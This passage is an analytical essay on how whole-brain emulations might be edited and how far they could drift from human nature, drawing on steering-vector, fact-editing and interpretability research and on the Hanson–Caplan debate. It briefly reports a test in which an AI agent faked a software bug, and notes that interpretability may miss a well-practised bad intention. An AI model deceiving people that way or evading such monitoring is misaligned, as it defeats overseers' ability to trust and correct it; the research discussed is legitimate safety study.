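Steering can improve behaviour on average and still do the opposite of what the editor wants in many cases. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites 2024 work by Daniel Tan and colleagues in which the standard method moved behaviour the wrong way on 30 to 50 per cent of inputs. Its proposed explanation is that, in certain directions, a small change in activity has a large and erratic effect on what the model writes. In the paper's experiments, the part of a steering vector that lay along those directions, used alone, reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer tested.

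Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that steering would be unreliable, using 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the difference between recordings pointed in roughly the same direction for each pair of examples, and when recordings from the two kinds of example separated clearly along the vector. He concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. An editor could check an emulation's recordings for both signs before changing anything.

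Side effects are common even when steering works. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards about fifty behaviours each and measured the effect on 67. Steering towards one behaviour typically altered 22 to 33 others, between a third and a half of those measured. Many of the effects were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. In one model, steering towards "initiative" changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

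Some links between traits held in only one direction, or reversed when the other trait was edited. Making one model more thorough also made it admit uncertainty more often, but making it admit uncertainty more often made it less thorough. So an editor who finds that raising one trait raises another can't assume the reverse. The pattern was still fairly simple, with a single trade-off between long, detailed answers and short ones accounting for about 64 per cent of the variation. Ong and colleagues used only recordings of the unsteered models to predict whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease, and were right in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases they flagged.

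Such forecasts would be valuable for an emulation, because each bad edit the editor ruled out in advance would mean one fewer person made ill. But if a third of the forecasts were wrong, the editor would still need the tests described in the last section.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two models and scored each on how well it produced a chosen concept and on what it damaged. No method that changed the models' activity beat a well-written instruction without causing more damage elsewhere. One method raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, while other scores, converted to a common scale, fell by an average of 0.12. The damage generally grew with the strength of steering, and it tended to be worse for prompts in languages absent from the training examples.

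For an emulation, the counterpart of an instruction is a request. An owner who wants an emulated accountant to take more care should probably start by asking. Steering would be more useful where asking fails. For example, people can't stop feeling anxious just because somebody tells them to, and the accountant might refuse to flatter a client.

### Editing a stored fact

Steering lasts only while a program keeps adding the vector. Researchers have also tried to permanently change single facts in a model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

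In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model retrieves such a fact. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject, "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The most important places were often in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

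Their editing method, ROME, treats part of a layer as a table W that turns a pattern for the subject, k, into a pattern carrying what the model associates with it. To make the table return a new pattern v* instead, a simplified version of the edit is

W(new) = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. For k, the new table returns exactly v*. For another subject with the pattern m, the output shifts by (v* − Wk) × (k·m)/(k·k). If m doesn't overlap with k, nothing changes. If the overlap is a tenth, then a tenth of the edit leaks into facts about the other subject. The full method adjusts the edit to reduce leaks into commonly used patterns.

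In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether facts are best edited where they are found. Across many facts, they found almost no relation between where the tracing method located a fact and which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. An answer depends on a long chain of calculations, so an edit can override it at several points along the way. Finding the cells that become active when the accountant remembers her old address would therefore tell an editor less than one might expect about where to make the change.

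Editing one fact in a model also tends to leave related facts unchanged. If researchers change the name of Britain's prime minister, the model may give the new name when asked directly, but still name the previous prime minister's spouse when asked who the prime minister is married to. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues documented such failures in 2023. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for their effects on related facts, and found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods that altered the model's parameters.

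Newer methods cause less damage but haven't solved this. Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2025) restricted each edit to directions that left the model's output unchanged on a sample of its existing knowledge, which let them make thousands of edits before the model deteriorated. But Wanli Yang and colleagues found the same year that many earlier tests had been too easy, because they gave the model part of the correct answer while scoring it. Under more realistic conditions, average success fell from 96.8 to 38.5 per cent.

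A person's beliefs are probably at least as connected. If an editor made the accountant believe that she had grown up in Leeds instead of Bristol, she would still remember her school, her parents' accents and the view of the harbour. She would soon notice that something was wrong, or might invent a story to reconcile the new belief with her memories. If the owner only wants her to know a new fact, it would be easier to tell her and let her work out the consequences.

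### Reading and exchanging thoughts

In 2026, researchers reached some of these consequences by changing the concept a model was currently using. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

They begin with the effect of a small change in activity at one layer on the model's final layer, now or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a table J for that layer. The model already has a table W that converts final activity into a score for every word. Leaving out a rescaling step, they can therefore score the words associated with any activity h by calculating

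scores = W J h

The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model is working on. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" scored highest. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones.

The researchers could also swap one concept for another. When the model was asked to think of a sport and silently chose soccer, they replaced the soccer pattern with an equal amount of the rugby pattern, and the model answered that it had thought of rugby. Across many categories, such a swap put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

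*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside a model while it was processing a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued to write in Spanish. The edit changed several conclusions that depended on the concept, which edits to stored facts often fail to do, but it did not change the automatic skill of writing in the passage's language. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of human consciousness inspired the work, write that this kind of experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists".

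In an emulation, an exchange like this might make the accountant treat a familiar client as a stranger throughout a meeting. It would not erase what she knows about the client, and she would have access to that knowledge again as soon as the editor stopped.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to make a lasting change. They interrupted a smaller model partway through its tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on thoughtful answers about honesty, but never on how to continue the tasks. On a test in which an agent had faked a software bug, the model's dishonesty score later fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect. When the researchers removed the patterns for words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. For people, the closest counterpart is probably practising a way of thinking until it becomes a habit, which an emulation could do without being edited.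 An editor could still use the method to check whether the habit had taken hold before the accountant faced a temptation.

#### What remains unexplained

The readable patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. They affect what a model can report far more than this share suggests, but most of the model's processing lies elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues list several other gaps. Their method names only concepts that the model's vocabulary contains as a single item, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two unrelated words. When the method lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the three are connected, and some of its lists make no sense to anyone. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter this part of the model's activity, and they don't think the method is enough to detect bad intentions,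 since a well-practised bad habit might bypass it.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts the main result and reproduced its core on a different model. In the commentary, he expects the method to be useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can test, but he also expects it to produce many false positives and miss important things. He is not convinced by all the more detailed claims, some of which may not hold for other models.

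By late 2026, researchers can identify some of the concepts a language model is using, replace some concepts with others and shift some traits, but they can't break a model down into named parts and use them to predict what it will do without running it.

### What neuroscientists can already change

Some experiments on living brains come surprisingly close to these edits, although they reach far fewer cells.

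*Memories.* In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues altered mice so that neurons active during a chosen period would later respond to light. They shocked the mice in one box, then moved them to another and shone light on the cells in the hippocampus that had been tagged during the shock. The mice froze, as if they remembered the shock. A year later, the same laboratory tagged cells while mice explored a harmless box, then switched those cells on while shocking the mice in a different one. When the mice were returned to the first box, they froze, although they had never been shocked there.

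Roger Redondo and colleagues (2014) changed the feeling attached to a memory. They reactivated the cells that male mice had used to remember a shock while the mice were with females. Activating these cells had previously made the mice avoid a place, but afterwards it attracted them. The same procedure failed with cells in the amygdala that were also part of the memory. As with facts in language models, finding where the memory was active was not enough to show where to edit it.

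An editor could do this without tagging any cells, because a log would record every neuron that fired. To reach a memory from before the scan, the editor could ask the accountant to recall the dog that bit her, note which cells became active, and reactivate them while she felt safe. This could change how she feels about that one event. Human memories have many more associations than a mouse's memory of a box, so the fear might survive in some of them.

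Removing a memory may require changes to synapses. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) tagged synapses that grew as mice learned to balance on a turning rod, then used light to shrink them. The mice lost much of the skill. Shrinking synapses tagged during a different task did not have this effect. In an emulation, an editor could look for the relevant synapses by having one copy spend a day learning a skill while another did something else, then comparing their saved states. The synapses that changed only in the first copy would be the best candidates. This might let the editor remove a recent skill or habit, provided that later learning hadn't come to depend on the same synapses.

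*Words.* Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whom motor neuron disease had left almost unable to speak clearly. A computer turned his brain activity into text from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and eventually got about 97 per cent of the words right. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. They could sometimes detect numbers that participants were silently counting.

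An editor could use decoding to make an edit depend on what someone is thinking. A program could reduce the accountant's anxiety only while she rehearsed a difficult phone call in her head. It could also compare her silent words with her spoken ones during a test of honesty. These decoders mostly read areas involved in producing speech, so they would miss an intention she never put into words. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) recovered the gist of stories from brain scans covering a wider area, after each participant had spent about 16 hours in the scanner. A decoder trained on one person failed on others, and participants could defeat it by deliberately thinking about something else.

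For ten days, Katherine Scangos and colleagues (2021) recorded from ten electrodes in the brain of a woman with severe depression. They found a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her worst symptoms, and another site where stimulation relieved them. A permanent implant then stimulated the second site for six seconds whenever it detected the pattern. Her symptoms improved quickly, but she was only one patient, and hope or her doctors' attention may have contributed.

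An editor could use the same arrangement to correct an emulation's mood automatically. A program would make a brief change when it detected a particular state, rather than constantly altering every receptor of one type. This might avoid some of the side effects of a drug-like edit, because the emulation would be unaltered most of the time. The editor would have to know what the bad state looks like in that person and what relieves it, but not why the remedy works.

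### Would an emulation be easier to read than a language model?

People have studied human minds for far longer than language models. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* gives this as a reason to expect emulations to be more interpretable than other human-level AI. Psychologists already have tests for memory, attention and mood, and know a good deal about how these relate to one another. Decades of experiments on animals and patients have shown roughly which brain regions handle vision, movement, fear and speech. Researchers have no such map of a new language model, though they can often reuse methods from the last one.

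A brain's anatomy also provides clues that a language model lacks. In the language model, the readable patterns are spread over the same units that do everything else. Dehaene and colleagues think the brain probably evolved large cells with long connections specifically to share conscious information between regions. If they are right, a scan would show an editor which cells to examine first for the accountant's conscious thoughts.

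The accountant could report what she noticed after each edit, and she would have good reason to help if the edit was meant to relieve her anxiety. But people often misreport what goes on in their minds. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the time, the volunteers didn't notice the swap, and they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Emulations are also no longer unusual in being able to report on changes made to them. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept such as lightning into a model's activity and asked whether it detected an implanted thought, it named the concept in most trials.

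An emulation would be harder to read than a language model for several reasons. A language model's activity passes through a fixed series of layers for each word, and researchers can compare the same layer across texts, whereas a brain's activity keeps circulating and has no fixed endpoint. Gurnee's method also relies on calculating how a change in activity will affect later words, and chaotic activity in a brain could make this calculation useless over more than a short time, as it can for gradient training. The accountant's thoughts also include images, movements and bodily feelings, and a vocabulary doesn't have a name for each of these.

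An editor would also have to track billions of neurons, along with slow chemical changes that could alter what a pattern does from one day to the next. Language models usually keep their parameters fixed while people use them, so a vector that works one day will still work later, but an emulation that learns might gradually diverge from the recordings.

People also differ from one another much more than copies of one model do. Thousands of researchers can study the same open language model and build on one another's labels, but a neuron in one person has no exact counterpart in another. Tang's decoder had this problem even with coarse brain scans. An owner with many copies of one accountant would partly avoid this problem, since the copies could share labels as well as edits. This is another reason to concentrate on a few people.

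An emulation would probably be easier to label but harder to trace. Editors should be able to read moods, sensations and silent speech first, because they could produce examples at will and check the results against what the person said. Values would be harder to read, because the accountant can't switch her concern for her children on and off to provide two sets of recordings, and a decoder trained on her speech would find only the values she puts into words.

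### How long would the opaque period last?

Hanson's forecasts apply to the period when people can copy brains but cannot usefully reorganize them. Emulations might shorten that period, because neuroscientists could experiment on every cell of a running brain, and emulated neuroscientists could work faster than biological ones.

Suppose that reaching a useful understanding would take today's neuroscientists 300 years. If a fraction f of the work has to happen at ordinary speed, for instance because it needs living tissue, and emulated researchers do the rest at s times human speed, the time becomes

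300 × (f + (1 − f)/s) years

If s is 1,000 and none of the work is slow, this is less than four months. If 1 per cent of the work is slow, it takes about three years, and if 10 per cent is slow, about 30. The figure of 300 years is only an illustration, as no one knows the real one. The first emulations might also run no faster than people, or slower, as the largest brain models do now. In that case, they would speed up the work only by making experiments easier.

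Easier experiments don't guarantee understanding, as Jonas and Kording found with their simulated chip. Progress on language models is more encouraging. Within a few years, researchers with full access to the models have gone from labelling single units to swapping one concept for another, though large parts of the models remain unexplained. That pace suggests that researchers would partly understand emulations soon after the first ones were built, but would need much longer to understand them completely. Welfare rules could slow this work, since experiments on an emulated person, unlike experiments on a chip, may harm somebody.

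AI systems might do much of this work. They already write the contrasting prompts for persona vectors. Ong and colleagues used an AI system to score about 128,000 pieces of text from each model on 67 behaviours, which no team of people could have done in a reasonable time. If AI systems can run whole research projects before anyone emulates a human brain, as now seems quite likely, they could start work on the first emulation immediately. They could also improve neuroscience beforehand, in which case the emulation's makers might understand much of it from the start, as Byrnes expects for different reasons.

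An AI can easily produce a plausible label for a pattern of activity in an emulation, but to check the label, someone has to change the pattern and see whether the emulated person behaves as the label predicts. This may take minutes for a mood, but for loyalty or love it could take years of subjective time, and the person might hide the result. So some parts of the mind would probably be understood before others, and owners could edit fear and attention knowing what the patterns meant while still changing deeper motives by trial and error.

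## How fast could edited emulations move away from human nature?

Owners who change emulations' motives by trial and error might eventually produce workers whom nobody today would recognize as people, or only workers who are calmer and more diligent than most. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely, partly because they consider different kinds of change and measure time differently.

### What would count as leaving the human range?

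Suppose the typical emulation is 2 standard deviations more conscientious than the typical person. About one person in 44 is already that conscientious, so someone who met a single emulation would notice nothing odd. The population would have shifted, but each member would still be within the human range. Hanson mostly expects changes like this. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, he predicts that emulations will be less neurotic, less sexual and less averse to death than people today, but that "almost all are near the range of human variation".

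Emulations might instead combine extreme traits that seldom occur together. If a trait is normally distributed, about one person in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above average in it. If three such traits are unrelated, about one person in 400 million is that extreme in all of them, or roughly twenty people alive today. For four traits, it is about one in 300 billion, and Hanson's estimates imply that at most about 220 billion people have ever lived. A worker with all four traits would therefore probably be the first person to combine them, even though each trait already occurs in humans.

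An emulation could also fall outside the human range in a single trait, for example by needing no sleep or caring only about one company's accounts.

An edit can leave each emulation within the human range and still make their society very unusual. Hanson thinks emulations may suppress their sexuality with edits that act like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. About 1 per cent of people in a British survey that Anthony Bogaert analysed in 2004 said they had never felt sexual attraction to anyone. An emulation with this edit would resemble some people alive today, but no human city has consisted entirely of such people.

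Behaviour can change greatly without any edit. Hanson argues that new habits come mostly from people adapting to new situations, as when farmers accepted hard, tedious work and strict social classes that foragers would have rejected. Caplan replied at Econlib that Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome make perfect sense to him, so human nature must be largely constant. Both could be right, since much the same kind of brain can learn very different customs, and so strange customs among emulations would not show that their minds had left the human range.

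### What does Hanson predict?

In Hanson's scenario, wages fall close to the cost of running an emulation by the time people have scanned a thousand humans and found a thousand useful tweaks. In a later chapter, *Variations*, he writes that after "an initial burst of exploration", the number of workable tweaks keeps growing slowly but "perhaps does not add much value". New tweaks, luck and better knowledge of which clan suits which job help the most successful clans gain a slightly larger share of the economy.

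This forecast depends on how large the tweaks are and whether their effects add up. If a thousand tweaks each raised the same trait by 0.1 standard deviations and their effects added up, the trait would rise by 100 standard deviations. Hanson can expect ems to stay near the human range only if he assumes that most tweaks have smaller effects, affect different traits or overlap.

According to a 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hanson allows for fairly quick tweaks that at most double IQ before their benefits diminish. IQ scores rank people instead of measuring an amount, so doubling one has no clear meaning. Taken literally, doubling would raise an average person's score from 100 to 200, which is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, about one person in 75 billion would score that high, so the largest tweaks Hanson allows would take intelligence to the edge of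 the human range or past it. The reviewer also considers the opacity of emulations one of the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book.

Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, after which "something else may happen, I know not what", as he put it in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. He does not claim that emulations will stay human indefinitely, so they could become unrecognizable within five calendar years without contradicting anything he says about the first year.

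### How could a year or two hold millennia?

Hanson expects the first emulations to run near human speed, but soon afterwards he expects most to run at between 250 and 4,000 times that speed. At 1,000 times human speed, a career of 100 subjective years would take about 37 calendar days.

Hanson supposes that the em economy doubles about once a month. This would astonish a biological investor, but an em at the typical speed would wait more than eighty subjective years for each doubling. The human economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so Hanson thinks ems would find their world more stable than we find ours. Drift could likewise seem much slower to ems than to biological humans. If a trait moved by 5 standard deviations over 1,000 subjective years, an em would hardly notice the change in any subjective decade, but biological humans would see all of it within a year.

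Hanson estimates the length of the emulation era from a rough historical pattern. He counts seven to ten doublings of the human economy in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the emulation economy doubled every month, ten doublings would take less than a year. He calls extrapolations like this "clearly fantastic predictions", because they rest on only a few data points.

In his rejoinder at Econlib, Caplan wrote that even if someone builds emulations, a one-in-a-million chance of the economy doubling every month would be generous. He argued that growth has many bottlenecks, such as zoning, regulation and scarce materials, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. Yet slower growth could leave more time for emulations to drift from human nature. If the economy doubled every seven or eight years, ten doublings would take about 75 calendar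 years, and emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 75,000 subjective years.

Caplan also points out that small risks accumulate over many generations. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the property of biological humans, he calculates, the chance of a seizure in one human year would be around 40 per cent, which implies about a hundred generations a year. The same arithmetic would apply to a harmful edit that any generation might adopt and no later one could withdraw. But the calculation assumes that the risk never falls, and rules that had worked for fifty generations might be harder to break. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" for humans and could say little about what would follow the em era.

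### Could competition force owners to accept harmful edits?

Shulman argues that a small advantage could displace nearly all workers who lack it, even if no owner wants to replace human nature. He expects owners to keep making copies until wages barely cover the price of computing. Suppose renting the computers to run an emulation for a month costs £100, an unedited worker produces £102 of work, and an edited one produces £112. Owners of edited workers can profit by renting more computers, which drives up the rent. Once the rent passes £102, anyone who runs an unedited worker loses money.

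Saved copies make this more dangerous because an owner loses less when a worker goes insane. Suppose an edit raises output by 10 per cent but drives one worker in a hundred insane each month. The owner can replace those workers from a saved state and still gain about 9 per cent, but about 70 per cent of the workers would go insane within ten subjective years. Someone deciding only for herself would probably refuse the edit, but an owner in Shulman's market might have to accept it to stay competitive.

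A commenter on Hanson's blog suggests that if researchers made one emulation do the same work with 10 per cent less computing, copies of it could take over a whole industry, and the researchers could charge a licence fee on every copy's wages. This would give many groups a further incentive to look for such edits. Some edits might make the software more efficient without changing the person, but a group paid by results would have little reason to prefer them.

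In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways competition could remove what people value. In one, emulations that spend all their time on repetitive work outcompete those that also play, joke, fall in love or make art. These activities may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies, but they might give no advantage in the new economy. In the other, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules until nobody conscious remains. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of his later book, adds that minds that outsource their thinking may become less distinct as individuals. Bostrom presents these as possibilities, and suggests that only a single authority able to limit competition everywhere could reliably prevent them.

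The owners of an opaque emulation could not easily replace its memory or judgement with a module, because they would have to know where that function begins and ends and what its signals mean. A reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping an emulation's intellect and removing its self-awareness, and Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this. Endless drudgery is a more immediate danger, because owners could move towards it through selection and crude changes to motivation.

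### Would owners want workers who think only of work?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks owners would quickly remove much of what makes emulations human. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he points out that he can already suppress sexual desire with a high enough dose of paroxetine. He expects employers to apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain so that workers' minds never wander. He also worries that if bosses controlled "wireheading" (direct stimulation of the brain's reward system), workers might never want to think about anything except their current task.

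Alexander sees this as a step towards an economy in which companies serve only other companies and no person benefits. He doubts that moral objections would prevent it, because even if 99 per cent of people were horrified, owners could copy the 1 per cent who accepted the arrangement.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, seemingly without much regard to how motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that are easy to miss while focused on the current task. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help to form. Hanson expects owners to repair and repurpose such parts of the mind instead of discarding them. He adds that Alexander, who combines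 a demanding job with writing long, careful essays, is the sort of worker an em economy would copy largely unchanged.

The knapsack trial supports Hanson's argument about stimulants, because the drugs made people work harder but choose less systematically. But an em who repeats the same hour-long task all day may not need to notice distant opportunities, and her owner can ask other copies to look for them. Hanson's argument therefore applies better to managers and inventors than to ems who do routine work such as checking invoices.

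He doesn't discuss the reward switch, Alexander's strongest point, in his reply. An opaque editor could build the switch without understanding ambition or pleasure, and would need to know only roughly where the reward system is and how to activate it. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues put electrodes in the brains of rats. To cue a turn, they stimulated the area that receives signals from the whiskers on that side, and when the rat obeyed, they stimulated its reward system. A person with a laptop could steer the rats up ladders and across rubble.

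Steering a rat with pleasure is easier than using pleasure to produce a good accountant. An accountant who received pleasure for every account she closed might stop checking them, unless her boss could recognize and reward careful work. Pleasure rewards might therefore spread first in jobs whose output is easy to measure. If they became the main reason workers did anything, the workers' motivation would be outside the human range, even if their memories and skills stayed the same.

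Caplan expects owners to scan docile people and treat them as slaves. According to Overcoming Bias, he told Hanson that this would make at least 90 per cent of the book's details wrong. At Econlib (2016), he added that there is little reason to think human control would weaken as the era went on. Hanson points out that men in America, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson writes that he can find no rationale for ems so docile that they lack human-like personalities. If Caplan is right, the population would shift a long way towards one edge of the human range without any edits, and owners would have less reason to edit such workers.

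### Would emulations soon become something else?

The online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that emulations will be obsolete almost as soon as they exist. It argues that employers will use improved versions because emulations are easy to alter, and that enough improvements will turn an emulation into a "neuromorphic" entity, a system that borrows from the brain without copying any particular person's.

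The author thinks engineers could change what an emulation finds pleasant by setting the number of receptors in patterns that genes never produce. They could easily try billions of variations. An employer would also want fast links to other software, workers it could switch on and off freely, and ideally workers it owed nothing.

These incentives seem real, but the edits might still not work. The author concedes that he is relying on instinct when he says with confidence that mass experiments would lead to mind design, and that much depends on whether an emulation still functions after someone removes or replaces parts of it. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on a system and still misunderstand it, as the simulated microprocessor showed.

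Early on, emulations may be most likely to change through fast links to software. An emulated accountant connected to a database could give answers that no unaided human could, while her brain stayed within the human range. Whether she is human depends partly on how we define the word. But if she came to rely on the software for judgement as well as facts, her behaviour could leave the human range even if no one edited her.

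### How far would fifty edits go?

A simple calculation shows what these disagreements depend on. All its numbers are assumptions. Suppose an owner makes fifty edits in sequence, and each moves the same trait by 0.1 standard deviations. If all of them push it in one direction, the total is

50 × 0.1 = 5

If each is equally likely to push the trait up or down, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance from the start is

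√50 × 0.1 ≈ 0.7

If 60 per cent of the edits push it up and 40 per cent down, the average movement is 1. So even mild consistent pressure produces more movement than chance alone.

If a trait follows a normal curve, an emulation of an average person that drifted up by 5 standard deviations would reach a level found in about one person in 3.5 million, which is extreme but still human. With the same drift, an emulation of someone who was already 3 standard deviations above average would end at 8, a level no human would be expected to reach. Drift is therefore more likely to take emulations out of the human range if owners start with extreme people.

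Random drift widens a population's spread without changing its average. If many people's emulations each receive fifty edits in random directions, the number more than 5 standard deviations above the original average rises about eightyfold, though such emulations remain rare.

Side effects follow the same rule. Suppose each edit makes the emulation more persistent but also lowers her care in checking by 0.03 standard deviations. After fifty edits, she has lost 1.5 standard deviations of care, although a test after any one edit could not easily have detected that edit's effect. If the side effects went in random directions, they would typically add up to about 0.2. Small side effects therefore matter more when an owner keeps making similar edits than when the edits are unrelated.

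The calendar time depends on how long each round of testing takes and how often it produces an acceptable edit:

time = N × t / (s × q)

N is the number of edits, t the subjective time for each round, s the speed of the emulation, and q the chance that a round succeeds. With one subjective year per round, a speed of 1,000 and no failures, fifty edits take about 18 days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

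| Assumption changed | Total movement | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 18 days |
| Each round takes one subjective week | 5 | 8 hours |
| Each round takes ten subjective years | 5 | 6 months |
| One candidate in 20 succeeds, tested one at a time | 5 | 1 year |
| One candidate in 20 succeeds, with 100 tested at once | 5 | 18 days |
| The emulation runs at human speed | 5 | 50 years |
| Each edit achieves 10% less than the one before | 1 | 18 days |

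A low success rate slows the owner much less if they can test many variants at once. Suppose only one candidate in 1,000 succeeds and each round takes ten subjective years. Testing candidates one at a time would take 500 calendar years. Testing 5,000 at once would take about six months, and 5,000 computers would be a trivial expense in Hanson's economy of billions of ems. But the owner would have to create 250,000 variants, so welfare rules would be a bigger obstacle than computing.

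How far edited emulations could move from human nature depends mostly on how quickly the returns from editing diminish. If each edit achieves 10 per cent less than the last, the total never exceeds 1 standard deviation. If each achieves 2 per cent less, the limit is 5 standard deviations. Testing time and success rates affect how soon emulations reach the limit, which could easily happen within a year or two. Hanson's forecast is therefore plausible if edits soon stop having much useful effect, but hard to defend if they keep adding up in one direction.

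The inverted U in drug responses supports Hanson on this point. Breeding, in which many small genetic changes add up, supports the other side, but it changes how brains develop, whereas an editor of emulations changes a brain that has already formed. Traits like contentment, which evolution had no reason to maximize, may also be able to change further than intelligence. Emulations could therefore stay near the human range in ability while their desires move outside it.

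### Which brakes would competition wear away?

*Fragility* is the hardest limit for competition to weaken. If large changes break a brain, no rival can gain by making them anyway, and competition can only fund more searches for ways around the problem. Diminishing returns are also hard to weaken, since nobody has a reason to adopt an edit that no longer improves an emulation's work.

*Testing* is much more vulnerable. Ten subjective years of tests delay an edit by less than four calendar days at 1,000 times human speed, but a rival that skips them can spend those days winning contracts. In an economy that doubles every month, output grows by about 9 per cent in that time. Hanson expects clans to be legally liable for their members and to control their behaviour, so a clan whose edited members often stole or broke down could lose its reputation and, with it, work everywhere. That risk would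 encourage tests for failures that customers notice, but it would do little to detect changes that don't affect work, such as an accountant no longer loving her family while still filing accurate accounts.

The need to work with unedited colleagues would restrain the first edits. An emulation that can't follow a joke, read a client's mood or tolerate breaks would work poorly with people who can. But Hanson expects owners to copy whole teams together, and the members of many teams to socialize mostly with one another. An owner could therefore edit a whole team at once, so that its members suited each other and only a few had to deal with outsiders. As edited workers became more common, the pressure could reverse, because unedited emulations who wanted breaks and small talk might become the ones who were hard to work with.

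Old copies are cheap to keep, and Hanson expects owners to deal with a depressed or lovesick em by going back to a version from before the trouble began. Gradual drift could go unnoticed, however. If an owner rejects any variant that differs from its predecessor by more than 0.2 standard deviations, fifty changes of 0.1 in the same direction will all pass. Comparing each variant with the original would catch the third one. But competition might stop owners from going back to the original, because a copy saved 500 subjective years ago knows none of the current tools or customers, and retraining it costs money.

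How well *regulation* works depends on how many governments take part. Shulman warns that a country that permits more productive emulations could gain so much economic and military power that others would abandon their own rules. Hanson thinks governments could regulate copying through strong global coordination, but that the surveillance this requires would be hard to manage. Biological officials would also be far too slow, so governments would need emulated inspectors who ran as fast as the emulations they inspected.

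Shulman proposes joint teams of inspectors, with copies from each country that signed a treaty. Any member could report a violation. Regularly restoring the inspectors to saved states would keep their values from changing and stop them from carrying secrets home. The same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Shulman therefore wants people to shape the first emulations' characters through careful selection, testing and upbringing, since those emulations might write the rules.

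Regulation and testing are probably the weakest of these brakes under strong competition. They are also the most needed to protect values, because an edit can change what someone cares about without making that person fragile or less productive.

### What if AI gets there first?

Hanson assumes in his forecast that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. According to Alexander, Hanson bases this on conversations with experienced researchers, who typically told him that their own field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human abilities in twenty years. At that rate, a century would bring 25 to 50 per cent of the necessary progress. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers gave much shorter forecasts, and had not asked neuroscientists for a similar estimate of when emulation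 would be possible.

The assumption that emulations will arrive before human-level AI looks much weaker in 2026. Language models can now converse, write software and do parts of research projects, whereas the most complete model of a brain is a simplified one of a fly's. AI progress could still stall, and the abilities it lacks might be the hardest to develop. But anyone who expects emulations to arrive first has to explain why AI progress would slow so much or brain science would speed up so much.

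If AI systems already did most jobs, owners would have much less reason to edit emulations for productivity. People might still have their brains scanned to outlive their bodies. They would probably want their emulations to remain themselves, though they might edit out dementia or turn down an unpleasant emotion. Emulations could then drift from human nature slowly, according to personal taste, and the market that Shulman fears might never form.

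Emulations that did have to compete with AI would face greater pressure than Hanson describes. An unedited em might lose her job to software that never tires, and human habits such as joking and taking lunch breaks might not help her work with programs. AI systems could also propose better edits, which would raise the success rate in the calculation above. More importantly, they might find new kinds of edit when the old ones stopped helping. In expecting later tweaks to add little value, Hanson assumes that the people looking for them will understand the brain no better than he expects.
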